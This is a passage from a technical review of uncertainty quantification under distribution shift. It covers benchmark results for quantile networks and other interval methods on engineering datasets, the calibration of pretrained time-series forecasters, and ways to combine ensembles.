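*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) is the most systematic comparison so far. It compares 95% intervals from twelve methods, including a quantile network, on seven public datasets. It splits each dataset into source and target data by the value of a variable that could plausibly change when an engineer uses the model.

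| Dataset | Outcome | Source data | Target data under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Compressive strength | Up to 28 days old | More than 28 days old |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | The coolest 75% of hours | The hottest 25% |
| Yacht | Resistance of the hull | Froude number (a scaled speed) up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 |
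| Naval | Wear of a ship's turbine compressor | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
| Turbofan | Remaining life of an engine | Compressor faults only | Compressor and fan faults |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide level | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 |

The three grades of shift are:

- In distribution: a random 30% of the source data serves as test data.
- Soft shift: source and target data cover the same range, but the target data contain more high values. A case that is one standard deviation below the average of the shift variable has an 82% chance of entering the source data, and a case one standard deviation above it has an 18% chance. (The turbofan source data instead include a fifth of the engines from the collection with fan faults.)
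- Hard shift: the division in the table, with no overlap in the first five datasets.

The quantile network has two hidden layers of ReLU units and outputs the 2.5%, 50% and 97.5% quantiles, which are then sorted. Lawal and colleagues trained each method on at most 3,000 rows and repeated every run with five random seeds. They tuned all methods only on source data, as an engineer would have to before using a model somewhere new.

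The table gives average coverage over the seven datasets. The worst subgroup is the one with the worst coverage among several bands of a physical variable, such as the age of the concrete. The last column gives the average width of the intervals under hard shift, as a percentage of the outcome's full range.

| Method | In distribution | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
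|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, conformal | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
| Network with dropout at prediction time | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| Conformalized quantile regression (boosted trees) | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 26% |
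| Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 29% |
| Constant-width conformal (boosted trees) | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Boosted trees with pinball loss | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 25% |
| **Quantile network** | **90%** | **85%** | **77%** | **46%** | **27%** |
| NGBoost (boosted trees that predict a normal distribution) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |

The twelfth method, weighted conformalized quantile regression, declines to give an interval for most cases under hard shift.

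The quantile network's coverage was already five percentage points below its nominal level in distribution. Soft shift lowered coverage by another five points on average. That drop is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but in the worst subgroup only 77% of outcomes fell inside the intervals. For concrete, yachts and ships, the subgroups are bands of the shift variable, so coverage probably fell most for data far from most of the source data. Hard shift lowered coverage by 44 points from its in-distribution level, and this drop is significant.

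No method is clearly better under hard shift. Gaussian processes, whose intervals grow with distance from the training data, had the highest coverage, but their intervals spanned more than half of the outcome's range. Lawal and colleagues ranked the eleven methods in the table by interval score and found no systematic difference between them (p = 0.63). With only seven datasets, the test had little power, so the methods may still differ. Three of the datasets come from simulators, and the training sets were small for neural networks.

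### Extrapolation compared with conditional shift

The kind of hard shift affected coverage more than the choice of method did. On the five datasets that required extrapolation, the eleven methods covered 46% of outcomes on average, and single results ranged from 0% to 100%. On the turbofan and air-quality data, which have a conditional shift, they averaged 81%, with a range of 53% to 99%. In a conditional shift, the recorded inputs resemble the training inputs, but an unrecorded variable has changed, like the lifts in the courier example. That variable is the type of fault for the engines, and the season and the age of the device for the air sensors.

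The results under extrapolation depended on what each method predicts beyond the range of its training data. For example, buildings with 40% glazing had an average heating load of 25.4 kWh per square metre. Two tree-based methods predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25% glazing, because a tree predicts the same value for every input beyond its last split. Their intervals also stayed where they were at 25% glazing, and tree-based methods covered between 2% and 4% of these buildings. An ensemble of ReLU networks continued the trend and predicted 24.5.

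Continuing a trend in a straight line can produce much larger errors than predicting a constant. The quantile network had the best interval score of all methods on the power plant data, probably because output there falls almost linearly with temperature. But under hard shift, its point predictions had the largest average error across the seven datasets, at 39% of the outcome's range, compared with 18% or 19% for most of the tree-based methods.

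Conditional shift did less damage in these two datasets, but there is no general reason to expect that. For example, closing the bridge cut the coverage of the firm's intervals to 41%, even though the model did not have to extrapolate. Conditional shift is also harder to notice. In the air-quality data, at most 1.6% of target cases lay outside the source range of any single input. Lawal and colleagues report separate results over time for three methods. Coverage was 93% to 97% on held-out hours from before December, but monthly coverage from December to March was between 69% and 93%. It dropped as soon as winter began, so good results in autumn gave no warning.

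### Why coverage falls as point errors grow

Lawal and colleagues compared how much each method's point error grew under hard shift with how much coverage it lost. The rank correlation was 0.74 across 77 combinations of method and dataset. Gustafsson and colleagues found a similar relation on their image datasets, with the tissue images as the clear exception.

The reason is simple if the width of an interval reflects the size of errors in the source data. Suppose the errors are normally distributed around zero and grow by a factor k in the target data, while the width stays the same. The coverage of a 95% interval is then

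$$2\,\Phi\left(\frac{1.96}{k}\right) - 1$$

The next table applies this formula to the median growth of the point error on each dataset.

| Dataset | Growth of the point error | Calculated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant, turbofan | 1.4-fold | 84% |
| Air quality | 2-fold | 67% |
| Concrete | 3.6-fold | 41% |
| Energy | 5.6-fold | 27% |
| Naval | 14-fold | 11% |
| Yacht | 70-fold | 2% |

This gives an average coverage of 33% for the five extrapolation datasets and 76% for the two conditional shifts, whereas the methods averaged 46% and 81%. The formula slightly underestimates coverage, partly because some intervals, especially those of the Gaussian processes, widened. But it explains most of the difference between the two kinds of shift. The firm's 80% intervals are even more sensitive, because doubling the errors would reduce their coverage to 48%.

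A small point error still doesn't guarantee good coverage. NGBoost had one of the smallest errors under hard shift but the lowest coverage, because its intervals were also the narrowest. Intervals have to widen as the errors grow to keep their coverage, but a quantile network learns its widths only from the source data.

### Tuning on source data doesn't carry over

Lawal and colleagues tested whether careful tuning makes the network more robust. For each method, they tried up to twelve settings and chose the one with the best interval score on a validation part of the source data (for one method, they used the squared error instead). They then checked whether larger improvements over the default settings on the validation data went with larger improvements on the test data.

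| Grade of shift | Rank correlation between the two improvements | Runs in which tuning beat the defaults |
|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Under hard shift, tuning helped about as often as it hurt, and the effects were sometimes large in both directions. For the conformal Gaussian process, tuning replaced the default kernel, which determines how quickly the function can vary. This made the interval score 419% worse on the naval data and 60% better on the energy data. Two settings can fit the source data equally well but behave quite differently beyond it, so the validation score can't be used to choose the better one there. Tuning is still worthwhile for soft shifts, where the source data contains some cases of every kind.

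### When a whole data source is held out

Volkov and colleagues report an even larger loss of coverage when predicting the tensile strength of steel. Their records come from several sources and cover many grades of steel, grouped into broader families such as carbon steel. They train boosted trees with the pinball loss to predict quantiles, then use held-out data to adjust the nominal 90% intervals. Because the model is not a neural network, its failures are better evidence about the data than about how networks extrapolate.

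| What the test data held out | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 MPa |
| Whole grades | 83.1% | 357 MPa |
| Whole families | 76.1% | 385 MPa |
| Whole sources | 37.6% | 412 MPa |

The intervals for held-out sources missed almost seven times as many outcomes as those for random records but were only 9% wider, so a user who looked only at the widths would have had almost no warning that they were less reliable.

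The intervals' coverage is 76% on held-out families of steel but only 38% on held-out sources, although new families sound like the harder test because the alloys are unfamiliar. Larger errors alone don't seem to explain the low coverage on new sources. On held-out families, the benchmark's point model has a root-mean-square error of 218 MPa. If the errors were normally distributed around zero, intervals 385 MPa wide would cover 62%, less than the actual 76%. On held-out sources the error is 277 MPa, and the same calculation gives 54%, well above the actual 38%. A plausible explanation is that predictions for some sources are nearly all too high or nearly all too low, for example because laboratories measure or record strength differently. Volkov and colleagues don't test this, and they caution that the four tests differ in more than one way.

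They also ran a simulation with a linear model and twelve groups of data. Nominal 90% intervals covered 90.6% of randomly held-out cases but on average only 54.3% of cases from two held-out groups. Across repetitions, coverage on the held-out groups had a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points. Coverage on one new group is therefore a poor predictor of coverage on another, so a firm's intervals could work in a second city and fail in a third.

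### Finding the likely cause

Once the firm has some trip times from the second city, it can check which side the misses fall on, whether the widths have changed and which trips the intervals miss. *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) gives an example of misses spread evenly across the predicted range. Its 90% intervals for the number of fungal species covered 85% of held-out observations, and coverage was between 84% and 87% in each quarter of that range. This suggests the intervals were slightly too narrow throughout, rather than failing in one part of the range.

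Several causes often act together, so a real dataset may match more than one row of the table. In the table, "usual" means the interval width the network gives to similar cases in the source data.

| Direction of the misses | Width | Subgroup pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | Usual | Similar everywhere, and also present in held-out source data | Overfitting |
| Both sides | Usual | Similar everywhere, but absent in held-out source data | A noisier outcome |
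| Mostly one side | Usual | Similar everywhere | A conditional shift that moves the outcome, often through an unrecorded variable |
| Mostly one side | Plausible, but typical of a different input | Worse as one input grows | Wrong units or standardisation |
| Either or both sides | The same for cases that used to get different widths | Only where the filled-in value is wrong | A missing input |
| Either or both sides | Usual | Concentrated in cases that were rare in the source data and undercovered there too | Covariate shift towards badly fitted inputs |
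| Often one side | Constant, or growing or shrinking steadily with distance | Only outside the source range, and usually worse further out | Extrapolation |
| Few misses on either side | Usual, but wider than necessary | Similar everywhere | A less noisy outcome |

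## Training one network on many datasets and using it on unseen ones

A network trained only on the courier firm's first city has no information about whether trips in a second city are slower or more variable. If the firm has data from many cities, it can train one network on all of them and include a sample of recent trips from the same city, called the context, in the input for each prediction. Using the context lowers the training loss because trip times differ between cities. When the firm opens in a new city, it supplies recent trips from that city as the context and leaves the network's parameters unchanged.

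### What the network can read from the context

Suppose trip times are normally distributed in every city with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and the cities' means vary around 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 3. The network with the lowest expected pinball loss outputs the quantiles of the next trip time given the context, averaged over all the cities that could have produced that context. The shorter the context, the wider its 80% interval:

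| Trips in the context | Ideal 80% interval |
|---|---|
| None | 10 ± 4.62 minutes |
| 4 | Estimated mean ± 2.84 minutes |
| 100 | Estimated mean ± 2.58 minutes |

If the firm knew the city's mean exactly, ±2.56 minutes would be enough. The extra width covers epistemic uncertainty, which here is the firm's ignorance about the city. Quantile networks trained on a single dataset leave this uncertainty out, but here the differences between cities add to the spread in the training data, so minimizing the pinball loss widens the intervals to allow for them.

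The right coverage is guaranteed only on average over cities like those in the training data, so coverage in a particular city can be much lower. The network also learns to infer from the context only what varied during training. Suppose the standard deviation was 2 minutes in every training city but is 4 minutes in a new city, where the mean is 10. The ideal network ignores the spread of the context trips, so its intervals cover only 48% of trips, whether the context contains four trips or 100. Training on cities with different spreads would solve the problem.

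This use counts as zero-shot because the network isn't trained on the new city, but the context does include trip times from there. A firm with no trip times from the new city therefore can't use the method to learn how trips there differ. A fair comparison with an ordinary network would let that network use the trips in the context too, for example to correct its intervals.

### How pretrained forecasters produce intervals

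The idea is well developed for time series, where the context is simply the past of the series. Time-series foundation models are networks that their developers train once on a large collection of series, for others to use on new ones. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, describe one with 102 million parameters, called t0-alpha. It makes a forecast in five steps:

1. Subtract the mean of the values so far from each value, divide by their standard deviation, and apply the arcsinh function, which compresses extreme values.
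2. Cut the series into patches of 32 time steps and turn each patch into a vector.
3. Pass the vectors through a transformer, whose attention layers combine information from different patches and from related series.
4. Output the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles for each future time step.
5. Reverse the normalisation.

If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the context, an output z on the normalised scale becomes

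$$\hat{q} = \mu + \sigma \sinh(z)$$

Suppose the firm makes the same trip every hour, and the trip times in the context have mean 10 and standard deviation 2. Outputs of −1.28 and 1.28 then give the interval [7.44, 12.56]. In a city where trip times have mean 12 and standard deviation 3, the same outputs give [8.16, 15.84], which covers 80% of trip times there if they are normally distributed. The first interval would cover 51% of them. Normalisation therefore corrects for a different level and spread even if the network has learned nothing about such cities.

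Training uses the pinball loss on the normalised scale, so series with large values don't dominate the loss. Meyer and colleagues keep μ and σ fixed at their values when the forecast is made, so the network must predict any later change in level or spread. About 12% of their 24 million training series are real, from 89 datasets. The rest are mixtures of real series or the output of random generators, which simulate things like interacting causes and sudden shifts. Training took 28 hours on four GPUs.

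The context can also include other variables, such as planned promotions. On 30 forecasting tasks with inputs known in advance, using those inputs raised t0-alpha's skill score (the percentage by which it beats a simple seasonal forecast) from 36.7 to 43.0, but made its forecasts worse on 11 of the tasks.

Three widely used forecasters follow the same general plan:

| Model | Parameters | Network | Quantile levels |
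|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | 119 million | Transformer with attention over time and across series | 21 levels, including 0.01 and 0.99 |
| TiRex (NX-AI) | 35 million | xLSTM, a recurrent network | 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 |
| TimesFM-2.5 (Google) | 231 million | Transformer | 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 |

TiRex and TimesFM already have successors, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3.0, which are more accurate. The calibration tests below used the older versions.

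### Three measures of calibration error

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026) tests 14 pretrained models, without further training, on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval, a forecasting benchmark. A configuration is one dataset at one sampling frequency. GIFT-Eval has only 23 datasets, so many configurations are versions of the same data, such as traffic speeds recorded every five minutes, hourly and daily.

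The study looks at the nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9. Let p_h(τ) be the share of outcomes h steps ahead that fall below their predicted τ-quantile. With H steps and Q levels, the pooled error averages coverage over all steps before comparing it with the nominal level:

$$E_{\text{pool}} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{\tau} \left|\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} p_h(\tau) - \tau\right|$$

The per-horizon error makes the comparison separately at each step:

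$$E_{\text{hor}} = \frac{1}{QH}\sum_{\tau}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left|p_h(\tau) - \tau\right|$$

The quantile-conditioned error also separates forecasts by the value of the predicted quantile:

$$E_{\text{cond}} = \frac{1}{QH}\sum_{\tau}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\,\Big|P\big(Y_h \le \hat{q}_h(\tau) \mid \hat{q}_h(\tau)\big) - \tau\Big|$$

For example, suppose half of the firm's predicted 90% quantiles are low and half are high, both one hour ahead and one day ahead. The table shows the share of trips below the predicted quantile.

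| Horizon | Low predictions | High predictions | All predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 86% | 98% | 92% |
| One day | 80% | 96% | 88% |
| Both | 83% | 97% | 90% |

The pooled error is zero because overall coverage is exactly 90%. The per-horizon error is two percentage points. The quantile-conditioned error is seven points, the average of 4, 8, 10 and 6. Each error is always at least as large as the one before, because each measure allows less cancelling between positive and negative errors.

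Predicted quantiles rarely repeat exactly, so the study has to estimate the conditional coverage. It sorts the forecasts by predicted quantile and fits a coverage curve that can only rise. If coverage falls as the predictions rise, this estimate can miss the decline.

### How large the errors are

The table gives the average errors, in percentage points, over the 55 configurations. The last column is the per-horizon error at the worst time step. The first five models output quantiles directly.

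| Model | Pooled | Per horizon | Quantile-conditioned | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 14.9 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 5.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 14.9 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Small | 5.2 | 8.3 | 12.3 | 15.7 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 16.5 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 17.1 |
| Moirai-Large (mixture of distributions) | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 | 15.8 |
| Chronos-T5-Base (probabilities of value ranges) | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 | 19.4 |
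| Sundial (sampled paths) | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 24.1 |

Models that output quantiles are among the best, but Moirai, which outputs the parameters of a distribution, does about as well. Sundial's intervals are much too narrow; those meant to cover 80% of outcomes cover only 40%.

The stricter measures are also more affected by chance. With 50 independent forecasts per time step, even a perfect forecaster would have a per-horizon error of about 4.8 points, and 13 of the 55 configurations have fewer than 50 forecasts. The study therefore tests whether the increases from one measure to the next are larger than chance would produce. Among the cases it could test, the increase from the pooled to the per-horizon error was significant in 82%, and the further increase to the quantile-conditioned error in 65%. But for the direct quantile models, chance accounts for half to three quarters of that second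 increase, so the 11.6 points for TiRex is not a reliable estimate of its true conditional error.

In some cases, real errors almost certainly cancel. Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle have a pooled coverage error of only 0.8 points, but coverage varies with the time of day, with errors of up to 38 points, and the per-horizon error is 9.8 points. The cancellation doesn't help someone who needs an interval for tomorrow's rush hour, because that interval has the full error for that hour.

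Errors also cancel between high and low forecasts. For weekly electricity use, TiRex has a pooled error of 0.9 points. Ideally, 10% of outcomes would lie above its 90% quantile, but 11% do when that prediction is in the lowest fifth and 4% do when it is in the highest fifth. Its 10% quantile has 6% of outcomes below it for the lowest predictions and 12% for the highest. The low forecasts are therefore too low and the high forecasts too high. The effect can be much larger, as when Chronos-T5-Small predicted congestion in Seattle and 29% of speeds were above its 90% quantile.

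Repeated values can produce errors even for perfect forecasts. Solar power at night is always zero, so every quantile is zero and every outcome counts as covered, even at the 10% level. Leaving out configurations where more than 5% of outcomes share one value made little difference to the average gap between the per-horizon and quantile-conditioned errors.

### Why other studies report smaller errors

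Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) conclude more favourably in *Beyond Accuracy* that such models are generally well calibrated. They tested Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0, TiRex, YingLong and an older version of TimesFM (2.0) on six datasets. On five of these (online reviews, shop sales, blood glucose, heart rate and crime reports), the average error over the nine levels was between 1 and 8 points, usually below 5. On the sixth, monthly patent filings, it was between 15 and 26 points for every model.

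Their figures agree with those from November 2026 if patents are included. With patents, TiRex has an average error of 5.6 points and Chronos-Bolt 5.8, compared with pooled errors of 5.0 and 5.1 in the later study. Adler and colleagues treat patents as an exception, but a user with a new dataset doesn't know in advance whether it will be another exception.

Meyer and colleagues report even smaller errors. Over all 97 GIFT-Eval tasks, t0-alpha's 80% intervals cover 78.4% of outcomes with equal weight on each time step, and 77.7% with equal weight on each task. On 12 of the tasks, average coverage was 79.8% for t0-alpha, 79.4% for TiRex, 78.3% for Toto and 74.4% for Chronos-2. The November study also finds TiRex better calibrated than Chronos-2.

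Most of the apparent disagreement comes from how much each measure lets errors cancel, as the results for TiRex show:

| Measure | Errors can cancel between | Error of TiRex |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 80% intervals (Meyer and colleagues) | Datasets, time steps and forecasts | 0.6 points |
| Error over nine levels (Adler and colleagues) | Time steps and forecasts for one series | 5.6 points |
| Pooled error | Time steps and forecasts in one dataset | 5.0 points |
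| Per-horizon error | Forecasts for one time step | 8.0 points |
| Quantile-conditioned error | Forecasts with similar predicted quantiles | 11.6 points |

The studies use different datasets, so only large differences between their results are meaningful. The first row is the least relevant to someone with a single new dataset, because intervals that are too wide on other datasets don't help if the intervals on theirs are too narrow.

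The same caution applies to the finding by Adler and colleagues that pretrained models are neither systematically overconfident nor underconfident, because they base it on an average in which too much coverage on one series offsets too little on another. For patents, the coverage of Chronos-Bolt's intervals was only about 3 points too low on average, although its individual quantiles were off by 18 points.

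Adler and colleagues also report that pretrained models are better calibrated than two baselines, but the baselines were weak. One was ARIMA, a standard statistical model that should be almost perfect on simulated normal noise. On that noise, its intervals' coverage was too high by an average of 24 percentage points across the four interval levels measured. Doubling the correct widths would raise coverage by 25 points, so the intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been, which suggests a mistake in how the widths were calculated. The other baseline was N-BEATS, a neural network whose settings they chose by its loss on the training data, which favours overfitting. These problems don't affect the figures for the pretrained models.

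A more informative experiment kept each pretrained network fixed and trained new output layers for it. Layers that predicted quantiles, Student's t distributions or mixtures of distributions had similar calibration. Layers that predicted normal distributions gave intervals that were too wide, probably because a few extreme outcomes increase the fitted standard deviation.

### Extreme levels and long horizons

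The software for t0-alpha and TiRex accepts any quantile level but returns the 90% quantile for all levels above 90%. On GIFT-Eval, 10.7% of outcomes were above t0-alpha's supposed 99% quantile. Meyer and colleagues tried extending the distribution with exponential tails that pass through the two outermost quantiles on each side, which reduced the share to 1.6% without retraining. Chronos-2 learns the 99% quantile directly. On the 12 tasks, 1.6% of outcomes were also above that quantile, even though Chronos-2's 80% intervals were the least accurate among the four models. Good coverage at extreme levels therefore doesn't imply good coverage in the middle, or the reverse.

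Calibration gets worse further into the future. In the November study's 21 configurations with both short and long tasks, the per-horizon error rose from 7.3 to 14.4 points as the average horizon grew from 49 to 737 steps. The error at the worst time step rose from 13 to 30 points.

Part of the problem is that many models forecast only a limited number of steps at once. To forecast further, they add their own forecasts to the context and repeat. If a model adds only its median forecast, it treats that forecast as an observation in the next round. Suppose each block of forecasts adds an independent error of the same size. An 80% interval that allows only for the latest block's error contains the true value 64% of the time in the second block and 48% in the fourth.

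Adler and colleagues compared two ways to carry uncertainty forward when a model feeds its forecasts back in as input. One continues the series separately from each predicted quantile, and the other continues it from 100 randomly sampled paths. Sampled paths worked better, but both methods still gave intervals that were too narrow 256 steps ahead, especially when the model forecast only 16 steps at a time. TiRex and YingLong, which don't need to feed their forecasts back, tended to be better calibrated.

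Separate 80% intervals for each future step also give little information about whether the whole series will stay inside them. If the firm has correct intervals for the next 24 hours, all 24 outcomes fall inside 0.5% of the time when the errors are independent and 80% of the time when they are perfectly correlated. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that quantiles for individual steps cannot determine such probabilities without an assumption about how the steps depend on each other. Someone who needs a range for a weekly total can use a model that samples whole paths or add such an assumption.

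### Forecasting the accuracy of language models

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a different kind of series, a language model's benchmark accuracy over the course of its training. Developers measure this accuracy regularly and want to predict how it will change. The usual method fits a logistic curve that relates accuracy to the model's average loss on a validation text. Hu and colleagues instead train a network of about 20 million parameters, called NeuNeu, on the histories of many earlier training runs.

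The context is the accuracy measured so far and the probabilities that the language model assigns to the words of a fixed text. NeuNeu outputs the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles of accuracy at a later point, and training minimizes the sum of their pinball losses. Several choices help it transfer to new runs. It receives the amount of computation between measurements instead of the step number. It also receives probabilities instead of losses, because losses have no upper limit. During training, Hu and colleagues randomly delete 40% of the accuracy measurements so that NeuNeu learns to work with gaps.

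The training data come from 144 combinations of model size and pretraining dataset, with 66 benchmark tasks each. For the tests, NeuNeu receives the accuracies from the first 20% of a new run and predicts the rest. The new runs differ from the training data in various ways:

- some have only a different random seed
- some use a pretraining dataset that Hu and colleagues left out of NeuNeu's training data
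- some belong to another model family, Pythia, including models several times larger than any in the training data

A further test leaves out 13 of the 66 tasks during training.

NeuNeu's point forecasts transfer well. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, its average error was 2.04 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 3.29 for logistic curves. On the 13 unseen tasks, it had a lower error than logistic curves, even though the curves were fitted to those tasks. In the revised version, NeuNeu's average error is 1.99 points.

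The 80% intervals covered 74.9% of outcomes in the first version and 77.6% in the revised one. Hu and colleagues call the revised version close to well calibrated, which is fair on average. But although they report errors by test condition, they give only a single coverage figure for all conditions together, which could hide large differences. For example, if a quarter of the outcomes came from unfamiliar model families, coverage of 82% on familiar runs and 64% on unfamiliar families would also average about 77.6%. The intervals would then be poor where users have no similar runs to check them on.

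The pooled figure also hides differences between tasks and between near and distant forecasts, and it is less precise than the large number of predictions suggests. If a run turns out better than expected, many of its later accuracies will lie above their intervals, so the figure's precision depends more on the number of separate runs than on the number of measurements. Coverage broken down by model family, by whether the task was seen in training, and by how far ahead the forecast is would be much more useful to someone planning a new kind of model.

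### Tables instead of time series

The firm's order book is a table with a distance, an hour and other inputs in each row. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN take labelled rows from a new table as context and predict the outcomes of other rows without further training. TabPFN gives probabilities for a fixed set of value ranges instead of learning quantiles with the pinball loss, but quantiles are easy to calculate from those probabilities.

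The calibration evidence from November 2026 is for TabPFN-TS, a version that treats forecasting as a table problem. Its average calibration errors were similar to those of the direct quantile models, at 6.3 points pooled, 8.7 per horizon and 12.0 conditioned on the predicted quantile. Like those models, it tended towards extreme forecasts. In one collection of hourly series, 17% of outcomes were above its 90% quantile when that quantile was low, and 10% when it was high.

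These results show that a tabular model can give reasonable intervals for time series. They don't show how well its intervals work on ordinary tables, especially when the labelled rows come from one city and the new rows from another. In a forecasting test, the context always comes from the same series as the outcome. A firm that gives TabPFN labelled trips from the first city and uses it to predict trips in the second still faces covariate or conditional shift.

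### How far variety solves the problem

The best argument for training on many datasets is that it works on average. Several pretrained models produce 80% intervals that cover, on average, 74% to 80% of outcomes in series they weren't trained on. In the engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, 95% intervals from quantile networks trained on a single source covered only 46% of outcomes under hard shift. The two results aren't directly comparable because the pretrained models had past outcomes from the new series, while the quantile networks had none from the target data.

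It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the variety of the training data, because the calibration studies compare finished models that differ in size, architecture, training loss and data. All 14 models in the November study learned from large collections of series, yet their pooled errors range from 4.8 to 14.7 points, so broad training data does not guarantee a low error. Measuring the effect of variety would require training the same network on different numbers of datasets and testing its coverage with the same context.

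The training data also have to be relevant. Hu and colleagues compared NeuNeu with LC-PFN, a network trained on artificial learning curves meant to represent learning curves in general. In the first version of their paper, LC-PFN's point forecasts were only about as good as those from logistic curves, while NeuNeu's were clearly better after training on real language-model runs.

Even with a very diverse training set, a network can't detect a change that happens after the context ends. If the city closes a bridge tomorrow, today's trip times look the same as before. The network can widen its intervals to allow for such events at their usual frequency in the training data, but this gives the right coverage only on average over periods with and without a closure. Old observations in the context can also make forecasts worse. For COVID-19 deaths, t0-alpha's CRPS was 22% lower when it received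 only the last 64 observations instead of all 182.

For a series with a reasonable amount of history, a pretrained forecaster is a good starting point, but its intervals need checking on that series. If they are wrong, using past outcomes to adjust the quantile levels often reduces the average error.

A firm that wants to train such a network itself should judge whether it has enough data by the number of cities rather than the number of trips, because the network has to learn how much cities differ, and a million trips from one city contain no information about that. With five cities, an estimate of the standard deviation of their means has a relative error of about 35%, even if the firm knows each mean exactly. The error falls to about 10% with 50 cities.

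## Making the network widen its intervals on unfamiliar inputs

A network trained on many cities can learn from their differences how wide an interval for a new city should be. A firm with data from only one city can't train a network this way. The pinball loss doesn't help, because it depends only on the network's outputs at the training points. If the training data contains no 12-kilometre trips, the loss is the same whether the network gives a 5-minute or a 50-minute interval for one.

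Suppose that on unfamiliar trips the noise still has a standard deviation of 2 minutes, but the centre of the network's interval is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The total standard deviation is then √(4 + 9) = 3.6 minutes. An interval that allows only for the noise, ±2.56 minutes, covers 52% of these trips. To cover 80%, the interval would have to be ±4.62 minutes.

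### Ensembles of quantile networks

An ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, trained separately from different random starting parameters and with the data in different orders. Their predictions are usually similar where training points are plentiful. Elsewhere nothing forces the predictions to be similar, so how much they differ can serve as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

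The simplest way to combine the networks is to average their 10% quantiles and their 90% quantiles separately. But the width of the resulting interval is just the average of the networks' widths, however much the networks disagree. If one network gives [7.44, 12.56] and another gives [13.44, 18.56], the averaged interval is [10.44, 15.56], which is 5.12 minutes wide, as wide as each of the originals.

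To include the disagreement, the firm has to pool the predicted distributions instead. As *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* explains for networks that predict a mean and a variance, that 2026 review splits the total variance into the mean of the members' variances and the variance of their means. Here that is 4 + 9 = 13, and the pooled 80% interval is [8.32, 17.68]. With quantile networks that take the level as an input, pooling takes three steps:

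1. Draw many random levels between 0 and 1 for each network.
2. Feed them in with the new input and collect all the outputs.
3. Take the 10% and 90% quantiles of the whole collection.

Pooling gives the right width only if the networks differ from the truth about as much as they differ from each other. The table shows the coverage of 80% intervals from a large ensemble in which the error in each network's centre has a standard deviation of 3 minutes.

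| Errors of the networks | Averaged quantiles | Pooled distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, so that they cancel in the average | 80% | 98% |
| Identical | 52% | 52% |
| Half of the variance is shared, so the average is off by as much as the networks typically differ from it | 62% | 80% |

On familiar data, averaging quantiles is often better than pooling. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (Schulz and Lerch, 2022) compared the two on simulated data without a shift. For Gaussian networks in the first simulation, averaging closed up to 12.5% of the gap in CRPS between a single network and a perfect forecast, while pooling closed at most 2.5%. Averaging also gave quantile networks a better CRPS in that simulation, although pooling brought their coverage closest to the nominal level. Most of the improvement came from the first ten networks, with little after 20.

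On unfamiliar data, the main danger is that all the networks in an ensemble make the same error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that an ensemble never explicitly compares a new input with the training inputs, and that highly correlated networks give narrow intervals even when their shared prediction is wrong. If every network extends the same straight line to 12 kilometres, none of their predictions accounts for a river on the way. In the engineering benchmark, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered only 60% of outcomes under hard shift.

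One way to make the networks differ more is to train each on differently weighted data, as if preparing it for a different distribution shift. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found that this detected unfamiliar inputs better than varying only the random starts, but tested it only on classification.

### Scaling noise and disagreement separately

*CLEAR* keeps the two sources of width apart and fits a scale factor for each:

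1. Train an ensemble of point predictors, and use the median prediction as the centre and their spread as the epistemic width.
2. Fit quantiles to the residuals, meaning the outcomes minus the centre, to get the aleatoric width.
3. For each candidate ratio between the two scale factors, find the smallest factors that give the intended coverage on held-out source data.
4. Choose the ratio with the lowest pinball loss on held-out source data.

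In simulations with one input, where data were scarce, the intervals from quantile regression alone covered too few outcomes and those from the ensemble alone were too wide. The combination had roughly the right coverage throughout. On 17 real datasets with random splits, combining a deep ensemble with simultaneous quantile regression gave 95% intervals on average 29% narrower than the ensemble's and 13% narrower than those from quantile regression.

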